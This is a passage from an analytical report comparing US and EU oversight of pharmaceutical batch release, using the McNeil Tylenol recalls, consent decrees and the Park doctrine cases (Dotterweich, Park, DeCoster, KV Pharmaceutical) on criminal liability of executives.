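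Some parts of the reform start earlier. Companies will need shortage prevention plans for prescription medicines from 23 December 2026, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new methods under official supervision, begin the same day. The trade article on the deal lists AI-driven quality control release among the technologies that might use them, though the reform does not specify how GMP would change.

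### One batch under both systems

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes a batch of 2 million tablets. The approved process allows three to five minutes for the last mixing step, in which operators add a lubricant so that the tablets don't stick to the press. The timer fails and the mixer runs for nine minutes. Too much mixing can coat the other ingredients with lubricant, which repels water, so the tablets may dissolve too slowly in the patient. The specification requires at least 80 per cent of the drug to dissolve within 30 minutes. The laboratory tests six tablets and all pass. A hospital group that buys the medicine has nine days' stock left.

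Under both systems, the operator first records the overrun, and the company puts the batch on hold and investigates why the timer failed and which other batches went through the same mixer. Testing more tablets would also be sensible. Suppose the laboratory tests 60 from the beginning, middle and end of the run. They all pass, but on average 88 per cent of the drug dissolves in time, compared with 94 per cent in earlier batches. A patient who takes the tablets this month is unlikely to notice. But tablets can dissolve more slowly as they age, and nobody knows yet whether these will still pass in two years.

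| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The quality unit, through whichever employee the company assigns | A QP of the manufacturer or importer in the marketing authorisation |
| What they must settle | Whether a thorough investigation explains and justifies the deviation | Whether the deviation was unexpected, its cause corrected and its effect negligible |
| What the company records | The deviation, the investigation and its conclusions | The same, plus the QP's certification in the register |
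| Who may overrule a refusal | No other department, but management can replace the head of the unit without telling FDA | Only another QP can certify, and the company must tell the authority if it changes its QP |
| Who is exposed | The company, and executives who had the authority to prevent a violation | The QP, the two authorisation holders, and executives where national law provides for it |

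A European QP could defend either answer on this evidence. A difference of six percentage points may well be negligible when every tablet is still within specification. A QP who thinks so should record the reasons and consider putting the batch in the stability programme. A more cautious QP could ask for an accelerated ageing test, in which the laboratory stores tablets in heat and humidity to see how they change, but the hospital would run out of tablets before the results came back. An American quality unit would probably ask similar questions, but its rules do not explicitly require the effect to be negligible.

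The hospital's nine days of stock are not part of either test. If the QP can't conclude that the effect is negligible, the QP should take the problem to the authority. Most QPs in the European QP Association's survey thought they would have to do this. FDA can decide not to act against a medicine in short supply. An official outside the company can then weigh the shortage against the risk, instead of someone whose employer will lose the sale. The new shortage prevention plans may also help, because refusing a batch is easier when the company has already arranged another source.

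If the QP refuses to certify the tablets and the plant manager still wants them shipped, the manager can't sign the certificate but can ask a second QP at the same site. Nothing in Articles 48 to 52 forbids the second QP from certifying what the first refused. In France, a dispute between management and the responsible pharmacist would have to go to ANSM. In the American plant, the manager might persuade the head of quality to assign the review to someone else, and no rule would require the company to tell FDA.

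If the tablets later turn out to dissolve too slowly, the European authorities will start with the QP who certified them, whose name is in the register. The manager who applied the pressure may not have signed anything. Under the Park doctrine, American prosecutors don't need the manager's signature. They don't need a defective tablet either, if the company released the batch without a proper investigation.

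If the plant is in Ohio and half the tablets are going to Germany, the quality unit can release the American half, but the German importer's QP then has to decide separately about the rest. Under the mutual recognition agreement, the tablets' dissolution rate does not have to be tested in Germany. The QP is supposed to consider any deviation that could affect compliance, but will know about the broken timer only if the American company reports it.

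## McNeil and the 2011 consent decree

When warning letters fail, FDA can ask the Justice Department to take a manufacturer to court. The two sides often settle by agreeing to a consent decree, a court order that a judge can enforce by holding violators in contempt. In March 2011 McNeil-PPC, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Tylenol and Motrin, accepted a decree covering three of its plants. The events leading to the decree are unusually well documented because a committee of the House of Representatives obtained McNeil's emails. McNeil also had a rich parent company with an excellent reputation, which makes it a better test of the quality unit than the small makers of sanitisers and creams that receive many of the warning letters.

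### Smells, bacteria and metal

McNeil supplied the US market from four plants. The one in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, bottled liquid medicines for children, and the one in Las Piedras, Puerto Rico, made pills.

In 2008, customers complained that products from Las Piedras smelled musty, and some reported nausea, stomach pain, vomiting or diarrhoea. McNeil tested for microbes, found none, and stopped investigating when the complaints declined. It received more than 100 further complaints before it discovered, in September 2009, that a chemical called TBA, from a pesticide on wooden pallets, had got into the packaging. McNeil should have told FDA about the complaints within three working days but did not. William Weldon, Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, conceded at a hearing in September 2010 that McNeil should have found the cause in 2008, according to the House Committee on Oversight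 and Government Reform's *Johnson & Johnson's Recall of Children's Tylenol and Other Children's Medicines* (2011).

The next problem concerned cellulose, an ingredient of the children's liquids. McNeil bought parts of a large lot, and the parts it used had tested clean. But the supplier had found the bacterium *Burkholderia cepacia* in other parts of the lot, which made the whole lot unacceptable under McNeil's own standard. FDA inspectors objected in mid-2009, and McNeil recalled almost 8 million bottles, although FDA's scientists thought the risk remote. Weldon defended the decision to use the cellulose in 2010, because no contaminated material had gone into a product. Joshua Sharfstein, then FDA's principal deputy commissioner, replied that if a lot has a problem overall, a company can't keep testing it to find the part it can use.

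On 1 May 2009 a customer reported black specks in a bottle of Infants' Tylenol. The specks contained nickel and chromium. McNeil did not complete a plan to correct the cause and prevent a repeat, according to the Department of Justice's *McNeil-PPC Inc. Pleads Guilty in Connection with Adulterated Infants' and Children's Over-the-Counter*. When inspectors asked in 2010 for a list of batches with particles since their last visit, McNeil listed 30, and an employee confirmed that there was still no plan. The probable source was worn pistons on the bottling line, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Little things' blossomed into big QA trouble at J&J/McNeil*.

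Customers, a supplier or McNeil's own staff had noticed each of these problems, but McNeil then failed to investigate it properly or to apply its own rules.

### Buying back the Motrin

In November 2008 McNeil told FDA that two lots of Motrin, a painkiller, had failed their specification because the caplets dissolved too slowly. They might not relieve pain as they should, though nobody thought them dangerous. The lots contained 88,000 packets, according to Medical Xpress (2010).

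On 23 March 2009 McNeil told FDA that it expected no packets to be left in shops and that a contractor would check. On 1 April it instructed the contractor's buyers to act like regular customers, buy every packet and say nothing to store staff about a recall. By 16 April they had made 250 visits, and an email that day reported that they had found 264 packets. That implied about 5,280 packets across 5,000 stores, or 6.3 per cent of everything shipped. Five days later McNeil told FDA that about 1 per cent remained on sale. There may have been a reason for the gap between the two figures, but a congressman interrupted Sharfstein as he was starting to describe the email writer's own view of the higher one.

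In May, a McNeil manager called the arrangement "a major win for us" because it would limit press coverage. The same manager complained that the marketing group had still not issued the purchase order, and that the delay had roughly doubled the cost to $400,000. That is about $76 for each of the 5,280 packets, which held eight caplets each of a common painkiller. McNeil was evidently paying to avoid a public recall, and another executive stated that aim in an email.

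Weldon and Colleen Goggins, who ran Johnson & Johnson's consumer business, told the committee that McNeil had kept FDA informed and had written to retailers in May. Both accepted that McNeil should have been more open. FDA knew from 21 April that McNeil was removing the product, and company emails described FDA's district director in Puerto Rico as unusually accommodating. But according to *Statement of Joshua M. Sharfstein, M.D* (Sharfstein, 2010), FDA did not know the likely scale of the operation or how McNeil was carrying it out. In July the agency told McNeil to conduct a proper recall, which happened in early August, more than eight months after the first report.

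Sharfstein blamed FDA's lack of power to order a recall. Without that power, the agency might have needed hundreds of separate court seizures, because the product was in hundreds of shops. Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, asked what use a new power would be to an agency that had gone along with a silent recall. Issa had a point, since FDA took about three months to respond to the April report, and a power to order recalls would not by itself have made anyone read it more carefully.

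### The recall and the closure

In a warning letter about Las Piedras dated 15 January 2010, FDA criticised senior management at both McNeil and Johnson & Johnson for not ensuring timely investigations. On 19 February the agency went above McNeil's management, summoning executives of the parent company and asking them whether McNeil's culture supported a sound quality system. Sharfstein gave this account at the first hearing, in May 2010 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2011).

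Inspectors returned to Fort Washington in April, sooner than usual. McNeil had stopped production days earlier because of particles in several liquids. On 30 April it recalled more than 136 million bottles. Besides the particles, inspectors found that one Tylenol product might have contained too much active ingredient, though no finished batch had tested high.

FDA reviewed more than 2,400 reports of ill effects and, overall, could not establish a direct link between a recalled product and any serious effect. Goggins (2010) also called the health risk remote in her testimony. This is reassuring about patients but weak evidence that McNeil's decisions were sound, because a company can release doubtful batches for a long time before one seriously hurts somebody, and each harmless release makes the next one easier to defend.

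### Did cost cutting weaken the quality unit?

Weldon told the committee under oath that McNeil's spending on quality between 2006 and 2009 had at worst stayed flat and had in fact risen, and that the number of staff had stayed constant.

McNeil's compliance department lost about half of its roughly 30 people, according to CBS News' *How J&J Allowed Its Tylenol Factory to Rage "Out of Control"*. McNeil said it would not comment on rumours or speculation. An anonymous former worker told Fierce Pharma that when experienced quality staff leave, "they take the routine with them", and small things such as worn machine parts get missed. Worn parts were probably the source of the metal in the Tylenol.

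After investors sued, a special committee of Johnson & Johnson's directors investigated. Its report attributed the recalls to poor management, staffing cuts and a badly handled merger, according to BioSpace's *Johnson & Johnson Blames Staff Cuts, Pfizer Deal for Tylenol Recall Flood*. It also described "an adversarial relationship" between some quality and production staff, and an emphasis on production volume over compliance. The committee cleared the top executives. I would put more weight on the admission about staffing than on the decision to clear the executives, since only the latter served the directors' obvious interests.

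Weldon's figures could still be accurate. Johnson & Johnson bought Pfizer's consumer business for $16 billion in 2006, and McNeil executives later said the deal had outgrown McNeil's quality-control capacity, according to Citeline's *J&J Bit Off More Than McNeil Could Chew*. If output rises by half and the number of quality staff stays the same, each batch gets a third less of their time. Headcount can also stay constant while newcomers replace veterans. So the quality unit probably got weaker relative to its workload, even if its budget never fell.

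After the recalls, Johnson & Johnson appointed a chief quality officer for each of its three business segments. Quality and manufacturing now both reported to one person, who reported to Weldon. The individual businesses no longer controlled quality, but the person who oversaw it was also responsible for output.

### Who could have stopped it

The quality unit at each plant had the legal power to reject the batches. The hearings contain no evidence that a unit tried to do so and was overruled. Investigations ended early or never produced a plan, so the units may not have considered rejecting a batch.

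The Motrin emails show how much the quality unit depended on other departments. Removing a defective product had to wait for marketing's purchase order, and McNeil's president, Peter Luther, complained about the cost while telling staff to proceed.

Johnson & Johnson could also remove people, and did so after the recalls. McNeil got new heads of quality and manufacturing and new managers at its two largest plants, and Goggins confirmed that some people had been fired. Luther was still president in September 2010, and Weldon called him a good employee. A new head of quality could reasonably conclude that the job carried more blame than the president's.

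Before 2010, a manager risked a delay or a recall by opening a full investigation but risked very little by not pursuing a complaint. Customers could smell or see some of the faults, which made detection more likely than usual, but they complained to McNeil, which did not always pass the complaints on. The emails about the Motrin became public only because Congress demanded them, and few manufacturers can expect such a demand.

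### What the decree required

The decree, which FDA (2011) announced on 10 March, named McNeil-PPC and two of its officers, the vice presidents for quality and for operations. Weldon had told Congress six months earlier that McNeil had new people in both jobs, so the decree probably bound the executives who had to repair the plants, not those who had run them during the failures. That is normal for an injunction, which controls future conduct and does not punish past conduct.

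The Fort Washington plant had to stay shut until an outside expert certified it and FDA agreed. The plants in Las Piedras and Lancaster, Pennsylvania, could keep operating while an independent expert drew up an improvement plan and reviewed certain production records, according to Johnson & Johnson's *McNeil-PPC Finalizes Terms of a Consent Decree with the US FDA*. McNeil also had to destroy the drugs in its control that it had recalled from the three plants since December 2009, MHL News reported.

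If McNeil broke the terms, FDA could order it to stop manufacturing or to recall products, the power Sharfstein had wanted over the Motrin. FDA could also charge it $15,000 a day plus $15,000 for each violation, up to $10 million a year. These fines were small for a company of McNeil's size, so the main threat was that FDA could halt production.

According to CPhI Online, the outside expert had certified all three plants by the time McNeil pleaded guilty in 2015, about five years after Fort Washington closed. Once FDA accepted that a plant complied, an expert had to keep auditing it for another five years.

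### The money

Some decrees also require disgorgement, meaning the company surrenders profits from medicines it made in breach of GMP, though McNeil's did not. Schering-Plough, an American drug company, agreed in 2002 to pay $500 million over failures at plants in New Jersey and Puerto Rico. Genzyme, a biotechnology company, agreed in 2010 to pay $175 million over its plant in Allston, Massachusetts. It also faced a charge of 18.5 per cent of its revenue from products filled at Allston if it missed deadlines for moving that work elsewhere.

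Disgorgement is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a company saves $100 million by neglecting a plant and has an even chance of getting caught. If it only has to hand back the $100 million when caught, it still gains $50 million on average. The rest of the deterrent has to come from the cost of closing and repairing the plant. That cost was substantial at McNeil, where Johnson & Johnson was spending more than $100 million on improvements and CBS News put the possible loss of sales at $300 million.

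McNeil's criminal penalty was much smaller. In 2015 it pleaded guilty to one count of delivering adulterated medicines for sale, paid a $20 million fine and forfeited $5 million. The offence was a misdemeanor, according to *McNeil-PPC Inc. Pleads Guilty In Connection With Adulterated Infants' And Children's Liquid* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania). The prosecutors' announcements mention no charge against any individual. The plea came almost six years after the complaint about black specks, and by then many of the managers involved had moved on or lost their jobs.

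### A strong remedy that FDA rarely uses

A consent decree can provide much of the independence that 211.22 leaves to the company to arrange. McNeil's management could not reopen Fort Washington by pressuring its head of quality, because the decision also needed the agreement of an outside expert and FDA. McNeil still paid the expert, so the commercial tie remained. But an expert who certified a bad plant would have to defend the certificate to FDA, and McNeil could not overcome a refusal just by reorganising a department.

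This protection arrives late. McNeil's decree came almost three years after the first complaints about the smell and eleven months after the company had closed its worst plant itself, so it did little to prevent the failures that justified it.

Closing a plant can also hurt patients. Weldon told Congress that children were going without McNeil's medicines, and the company expected to ship only 4 million bottles of children's medicine in the United States by the end of 2010, after recalling more than 136 million. Parents could buy other brands, but Genzyme's patients had far fewer options. Its Allston plant made enzyme treatments for rare inherited diseases, and patients ran short of them when a virus contaminated the plant in 2009 and interrupted production. The 2010 decree let the plant keep supplying medicines under supervision. A regulator has good reason to be lenient with a plant like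 that, and its owner knows this, so the threat of closure is weakest where patients depend most on a single factory.

FDA has obtained few drug injunctions lately. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, described a case against AniCell Biotech as one of the only drug-related injunctions of 2025. AniCell made unapproved animal treatments from the amniotic tissue of horses, so even this case was not about GMP at a plant making human medicines. Ryan and Schwendeman report in *2025 Significant Settlements* that AniCell had to destroy the products and, with a few exceptions, stop operating until it complied. FDA's warning letters far outnumber its injunctions, so a manufacturer that receives a letter has little reason to expect a decree.

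Ropes & Gray noted that injunctions take a lot of FDA's time and require close work with the Justice Department, and both agencies have lost experienced staff. K.C. Pharmaceuticals' repeated violations would have made it an obvious candidate for an injunction in 2026, but FDA sent it a second warning letter instead.

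## Dotterweich, Park and DeCoster: convicting executives who did not know

To charge a McNeil manager under the Park doctrine when the company pleaded guilty in 2015, prosecutors would not have needed proof that the manager knew about the metal particles. Judges developed this doctrine from a short criminal statute, in cases about repackaged heart tablets, rats in a grocery warehouse and contaminated eggs.

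### A crime that requires no intent

Section 331 of title 21 of the US Code prohibits a series of acts "and the causing thereof". Paragraph (a) covers sending adulterated or misbranded food or drugs across state lines. A misbranded product is, roughly, one with a false or inadequate label. Paragraph (k) covers doing anything that makes a product adulterated while a business holds it for sale after it has crossed state lines.

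Under 21 U.S.C. 333(a)(1), any person who violates section 331 can be imprisoned for up to a year, fined up to $1,000, or both. The offence is a misdemeanor, and the paragraph does not mention intent, knowledge or carelessness. A separate sentencing law has since raised the maximum fine for an individual to $100,000 when the offence causes no death.

Under 333(a)(2), the offence becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the person intended to defraud or mislead, or already has a conviction under section 333. A repeat offence requires no such intent, so an executive could commit a felony by failing, for a second time, to prevent a violation they knew nothing about.

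Shipping a batch of medicine that is adulterated because of a GMP breach violates section 331(a), and anyone who causes the shipment commits the misdemeanor. Congress reserved the heaviest penalty, up to 20 years in prison, for people who knowingly and intentionally adulterate a drug in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. That penalty covers only certain kinds of adulteration, which do not include GMP breaches.

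### Dotterweich and the "responsible share"

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. The government charged the company and Dotterweich. According to FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets*, the products included digitalis, a heart medicine, and cascara, a laxative. The jury could not agree about the company but found Dotterweich guilty on three counts. The trial court fined him $500 on each count, suspended two of the fines and put him on probation.

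An appeals court overturned Dotterweich's conviction because of section 333(c), which exempts a dealer from the misdemeanor penalties if it holds a signed guaranty from its supplier that the goods are lawful. Normally only the dealer would obtain a guaranty, and the judges doubted that Congress meant an employee's guilt to depend on whether the employer had one. They concluded that only the company could be guilty, unless the company was a sham.

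In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to restore the conviction. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a corporation can act only through people. If the law punished the corporation alone, some firms would treat the fine as a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business", a phrase he took from a congressional report. Because buyers of food and drugs generally can't protect themselves, he argued, Congress had put the risk of an innocent mistake on people in the business, who at least have a chance to learn what conditions the law imposes.

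The offence therefore extends to everyone with "a responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction which the statute outlaws". Frankfurter refused to define which employees have such a share, calling this "too treacherous", and left the question to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

Justice Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, replied that guilt is personal. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the shipments or took part in them. Murphy also pointed out that early drafts of the 1938 law had expressly made corporate officers liable, but Congress had dropped the clause. Even that clause covered only officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the illegal act. According to a Senate report, it would not have covered an officer whose subordinates broke the law on their own initiative while doing lawful work.

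Murphy has the stronger argument about the drafting history, since the Court adopted a broader rule than the one Congress had considered and left out. Frankfurter answered that officers had already been liable under the 1906 law, and that a Congress trying to toughen the law would hardly have exempted them without saying so. Congress also had a chance to undo the decision in 1948, when the Senate voted to limit criminal liability to violations committed "willfully or as a result of gross negligence", but negotiators from the two chambers removed the change before the bill became law.

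### Park and the rats

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 FDA wrote to Park about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse and rat droppings along the walls and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime Jello. FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. Park consulted the vice president for legal affairs, who said the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March and found the warehouse cleaner, but it still held contaminated food.

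The government brought five counts under section 331(k). Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. Park testified that sanitation was a job for "dependable subordinates" and that he could have done nothing more constructive as president. On cross-examination, he agreed that the president was responsible for any result in the company, and that the system for handling sanitation "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on all five counts. The fine was $50 a count, $250 in total.

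An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding any "wrongful action". In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the law requires responsible officers to find and fix violations and, primarily, to put in place measures that prevent them. He called these demands "perhaps onerous", but wrote that the public could expect as much from people who choose to run businesses that affect its health.

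Justice Potter Stewart accepted most of this in his dissent. He read Burger's opinion as describing negligence, meaning a failure to take the care that the situation called for, and agreed with that standard. He objected that the jury had never heard it. The trial judge had told the jurors to decide whether Park had "a responsible relation to the situation", without explaining the phrase. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. The trial judge had more or less admitted the problem, telling the lawyers that *Dotterweich*, which he considered wrong but binding, left the phrase to the jury.

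### What prosecutors must prove

After *Park*, prosecutors must first prove the underlying violation, for example that the company shipped an adulterated drug across state lines. They must then prove that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the executive failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough, although a company's bylaws and organisation chart will usually provide much of the evidence.

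Executives can argue in their defence that they had no power to prevent or correct the violation. The Court held that the law "does not require that which is objectively impossible". A defendant who raises this defence must produce some evidence for it, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had that power.

This defence is narrow. Being too busy or too far away is unlikely to qualify, because a president can usually change the system without being on site. The Court was willing to assume that nobody at the top could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, but that did not mean Park could do nothing about basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. The defence would fit better if the board had taken a plant out of an executive's control before the violation, or if a saboteur had got past every reasonable precaution. Park's lawyers never asked for a jury instruction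 on the defence.

### Why delegating did not save Park

Park's lawyer asked the jurors to imagine running hundreds of shops, and argued that anyone in that position could only hire good people and trust them. The Court did not treat delegation as wrong, but it held that the jury could hear about the 1970 letter because the letter undermined Park's claim that he had justifiably relied on subordinates. Apart from the head of the division, the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. After the problems in Philadelphia, Park had reason to know that this arrangement could fail, and he had the power to change it.

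The offence does not require an earlier warning, so a jury could lawfully have convicted Park without the letter. But the Court recognised that jurors "may demand more than corporate bylaws to find culpability". In practice, then, a warning makes a president who was merely in charge look at fault to jurors.

A chief executive with a quality unit is in much the same position as Park. Federal rules require the company to delegate quality decisions to the unit, but management still controls its budget and staff. If a batch is released without a proper investigation because three people were doing the work of eight, the chief executive had the authority to hire more.

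Suppose FDA sends a company a warning letter about late investigations at one plant, and the chief executive tells a well-qualified head of quality to fix the problem. Eighteen months later, inspectors find late investigations at a second plant under the same head of quality. That person's qualifications won't help the chief executive much, because the letter had already shown that the arrangement did not work. Evidence that the chief executive had paid for more staff, had someone independent check the second plant, and followed up on the results would help much more with a jury. FDA's habit of addressing warning letters to the top official matters because it gives that official notice of the problem. The agency gave Johnson & Johnson's executives similar notice when it summoned them in 2010 to discuss McNeil.

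The head of quality can be liable too. The Court said that more than one person can be liable for a violation, and few employees have clearer authority to prevent a bad shipment than the one who can reject the batch. This gives the head of quality a selfish reason to reject a bad batch, and to do so in writing. If the chief executive then ships it anyway, the written rejection helps the head of quality argue that they were powerless to stop the shipment, and helps prosecutors show who made the decision.

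### DeCoster and prison

Dotterweich and Park paid small fines. In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the main issue became whether an officer who did not know about a violation could go to prison. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Iowa, decided the case.

Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the company's hens and barns first came back positive for salmonella in 2006, and positive results became more frequent until late 2010. Before July 2010, when a federal rule began requiring egg tests after a positive result in the barns, the company had tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, and the result was negative. The DeCosters had got rid of salmonella at their Maine farms by following consultants' advice. They hired the same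 consultants for Iowa, but Quality Egg did not carry out all the recommendations effectively.

The government estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill from contaminated eggs in 2010, and officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg. Inspectors found live and dead rodents, and manure piled to the rafters of one building. The company's eggs tested positive at about 39 times the national rate. Investigators also learned that employees had falsified safety records and bribed an agriculture department inspector.

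Quality Egg pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanor. Jack and Peter DeCoster each pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanor. The government accepted that it had found no one at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated, and the DeCosters accepted that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sales. The trial judge found that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive" and sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

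The DeCosters argued that prison for an offence they had not known about violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away someone's liberty. They also called the sentences grossly disproportionate. Two of the three judges rejected both arguments. The lead opinion distinguished the case from vicarious liability, in which the law blames one person for another's act, because the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to fix conditions they knew about. The opinion added that three months was a short sentence, and that in 1943 another appeals court had upheld the same term for a company president over adulterated eggs.

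Part of this reasoning is weaker for medicines. The judges thought a misdemeanor would not gravely damage the DeCosters' reputations, and noted that the record showed no further civil sanctions. But a drug executive may also be excluded from federal health programmes, which can end a career.

Judge Beam dissented and would not have allowed any prison term without a guilty mind. Beam argued that salmonella is an inherent risk of egg farming, and that the company recalled hundreds of millions of eggs as soon as FDA alerted it. Beam also stressed that the testing rule took effect only in July 2010. That is a fair point about how blameworthy the earlier lack of testing was, but selling contaminated eggs was illegal whether or not the company had to test them.

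The Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case, though three of its judges would have done so. The U.S. Supreme Court (2017) refused to hear it.

### Do prosecutors have to prove negligence?

The Eighth Circuit's three judges disagreed about the role of negligence. The lead opinion found that the DeCosters had been negligent, but left unclear whether prosecutors must always prove negligence. Judge Gruender, who cast the second vote to uphold the sentences, wrote separately that prosecutors must prove negligence to convict an officer for a subordinate's violation. Judge Beam thought that negligence could not justify prison and doubted that the government had shown even negligence.

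FDA takes a fourth position. The 2021 version of its manual states that prosecutors can obtain a conviction "without proof that the corporate official acted with intent or even negligence". If that is right, the Park doctrine is true strict liability, subject only to the impossibility defence.

The opinion in *Park* supports both readings. Burger wrote that the offence involves "some measure of blameworthiness" and that an officer can usually prevent violations with no more care than society might reasonably expect. Both remarks sound like negligence. But Burger also refused to require proof of "wrongful action", and based the blame on the officer's failure to use the authority that came with the job. Gruender noted that the majority never contradicted Stewart when Stewart described its standard as negligence. That is some evidence for the negligence reading, but far from conclusive.

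The difference would matter for a chief executive who funds the quality unit properly, commissions independent audits, receives no warnings, and then learns that a supervisor has been inventing test results. A surprise audit might have caught the supervisor. The executive may be guilty on FDA's reading, because preventing the violation was possible, but is innocent on Gruender's, because a reasonable person would not have done more. Neither Park nor DeCoster settles the question, because Park had received a warning and the DeCosters had years of positive tests.

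*DeCoster* is therefore a narrower victory for the government than the prison sentences suggest. Two of the three judges, Gruender and Beam, agreed that imprisoning an officer for purely vicarious liability, without personal wrongdoing, would raise serious due process concerns. Andrews, a lawyer who co-wrote a brief supporting the DeCosters, told Bloomberg BNA that food executives would welcome Gruender's view.

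A judge, rather than a jury, decided whether the DeCosters had been negligent, because they had pleaded guilty and agreed to let the judge find facts at sentencing on the balance of probabilities. If negligence justifies the prison term, a defendant would want the government to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. But an executive who expects the judge to tell the jury that care is irrelevant to guilt has little reason to ask for a trial.

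### How FDA chooses cases

If almost any senior manager could be guilty, a lot depends on whom the government decides to charge. In March 2010 FDA's commissioner told a senator that an internal committee had recommended more misdemeanor cases against responsible officials, according to Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions*. FDA published its criteria in early 2011, after Ropes & Gray had requested them under freedom of information law. Staff should consider the official's position, relationship to the violation and authority to stop it. Knowledge and participation are not necessary but may be relevant. Staff should then consider seven other factors:

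- whether the violation harmed the public or could have done so;
- whether it was obvious;
- whether it was part of a pattern of illegal behaviour or followed warnings that went unheeded;
- whether it was widespread;
- whether it was serious;
- how strong the evidence and the legal case are;
- whether a prosecution would be a prudent use of FDA's resources.

Walsh (2011), in *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria*, rightly complained that the criteria are the same ones prosecutors consider in any criminal case, that FDA expressly declined to be bound by them, and that the Justice Department makes the final decision anyway. The criteria also focus on how bad the violation was. An obvious problem or an unheeded warning suggests that an executive was at fault, but no factor directly addresses whether the executive took reasonable care. A careful executive therefore has to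 rely mostly on official restraint, which can change with the government. For example, Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order describes criminal enforcement of strict liability offences as "generally disfavored".

### Is it fair, and does it work?

The critics' moral objection has hardly changed since Murphy's dissent. They argue that a criminal conviction publicly declares that someone did wrong, and that the government should not declare this about a person who did not. Defenders reply that nobody has to become a chief executive, and that those who do are well paid. The officer can also hire inspectors and stop a production line, whereas a patient can't test a tablet. This is a good argument for making executives take great care and for making companies compensate people they hurt. It is weaker as an argument for convicting an executive who did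 take great care, since the patient gains nothing from that conviction unless it changes how other executives behave.

Critics also doubt that these prosecutions deter violations. No amount of care guarantees that a company with dozens of barns or production lines will never commit a violation, so an executive can do everything right and still be guilty. According to Iowa Appeals, five business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argued in *DeCoster* that prison sentences would have a "chilling effect" because they make it riskier to be an executive in a regulated industry. FDA asserts in its manual that these prosecutions can strongly deter other companies, but neither the manual nor the opinions in the three cases provide data on this.

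Suppose, with invented figures, that careful management reduces the chance of a violation from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent. Under strict liability, being careful lowers an executive's risk of committing the offence by eight percentage points, which is still a strong incentive. Under a negligence rule that courts applied perfectly, a careful executive would face no risk, so the reduction would be ten points. Strict liability can therefore deter, contrary to what its critics claim, but they have a point that it punishes some careful people without giving anyone a stronger reason to be careful than a negligence rule would.

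However, courts apply negligence rules imperfectly because they mostly see documents, which a company can produce without doing the work. Quality Egg had written plans for preventing salmonella, but an expert found almost no records showing that staff at the barns had followed them. A strict rule gives executives a reason to care whether such plans work, not just whether they exist.

The case against requiring actual knowledge is stronger still. If prosecutors had to prove that an executive knew about a violation, executives would be safest hearing as little as possible. FDA's rules make this fairly easy, since they do not require a company to tell its senior officials about the investigation of a failed batch. Under the Park doctrine, an executive who never asks about failed batches can still be prosecuted, and has lost the chance to do anything about them.

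## KV Pharmaceutical, Purdue Frederick and the doctrine's use today

Few Park doctrine cases have involved anything like the release of a batch of medicine. The closest is the case of Marc Hermelin, chairman and chief executive of KV Pharmaceutical in St. Louis. In 2011 a federal judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail over morphine tablets that were too large.

### Oversized tablets at KV

KV made generic drugs, including slow-release tablets of the opioid painkiller morphine sulfate, and sold them through a subsidiary called Ethex. Prosecutors said Hermelin had decided to raise morphine production from an average of 4.1 million daily doses in 2006 to 10.6 million, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Former KV Pharmaceutical CEO pleads guilty to misbranding drugs* (2011).

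In May 2008 KV learned that a pharmacist in California had found a morphine tablet twice the proper weight, and that a Canadian distributor had found one about 65 per cent too heavy. A double-weight tablet contains roughly a double dose, and too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing. Both tablets came from a type of press called the BB2, which KV also used for many other drugs. In June KV told FDA about the morphine tablets and recalled several lots. But the government alleged that KV did not tell FDA about other oversized tablets it knew of, and that it knew the BB2 could produce them at random, according to the Justice Department's *Former Drug Company Executive Pleads Guilty in Oversized Drug Tablets Case*.

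Sample tests can miss a few oversized tablets, just as they can miss a few contaminated vials. The quality unit can stop a batch with oversized tablets only if someone reports that the tablet press is unreliable. Once KV knew its press was unreliable, every drug made on it was in doubt.

KV Pharmaceutical reported in its 2011 annual report that it had recalled three lots of a stimulant in October 2008 and lots of 18 other products on 10 November. By early February 2009, the recall covered more than 150 products and KV had stopped nearly all production. A consent decree in March prevented it from restarting until an outside expert and the FDA were satisfied. It shipped its first product under the decree in September 2010.

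According to *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (2018), by Bentivoglio, Bragg and two colleagues at the law firm Skadden, prosecutors alleged that after KV discovered the oversized tablets, Hermelin told employees to write as little as possible about them and tried to usurp the role of the quality control team. The government did not allege that Hermelin knew the tablets were oversized when KV shipped them. It didn't need to, because under the Park doctrine his authority to prevent the shipments was enough to make him liable.

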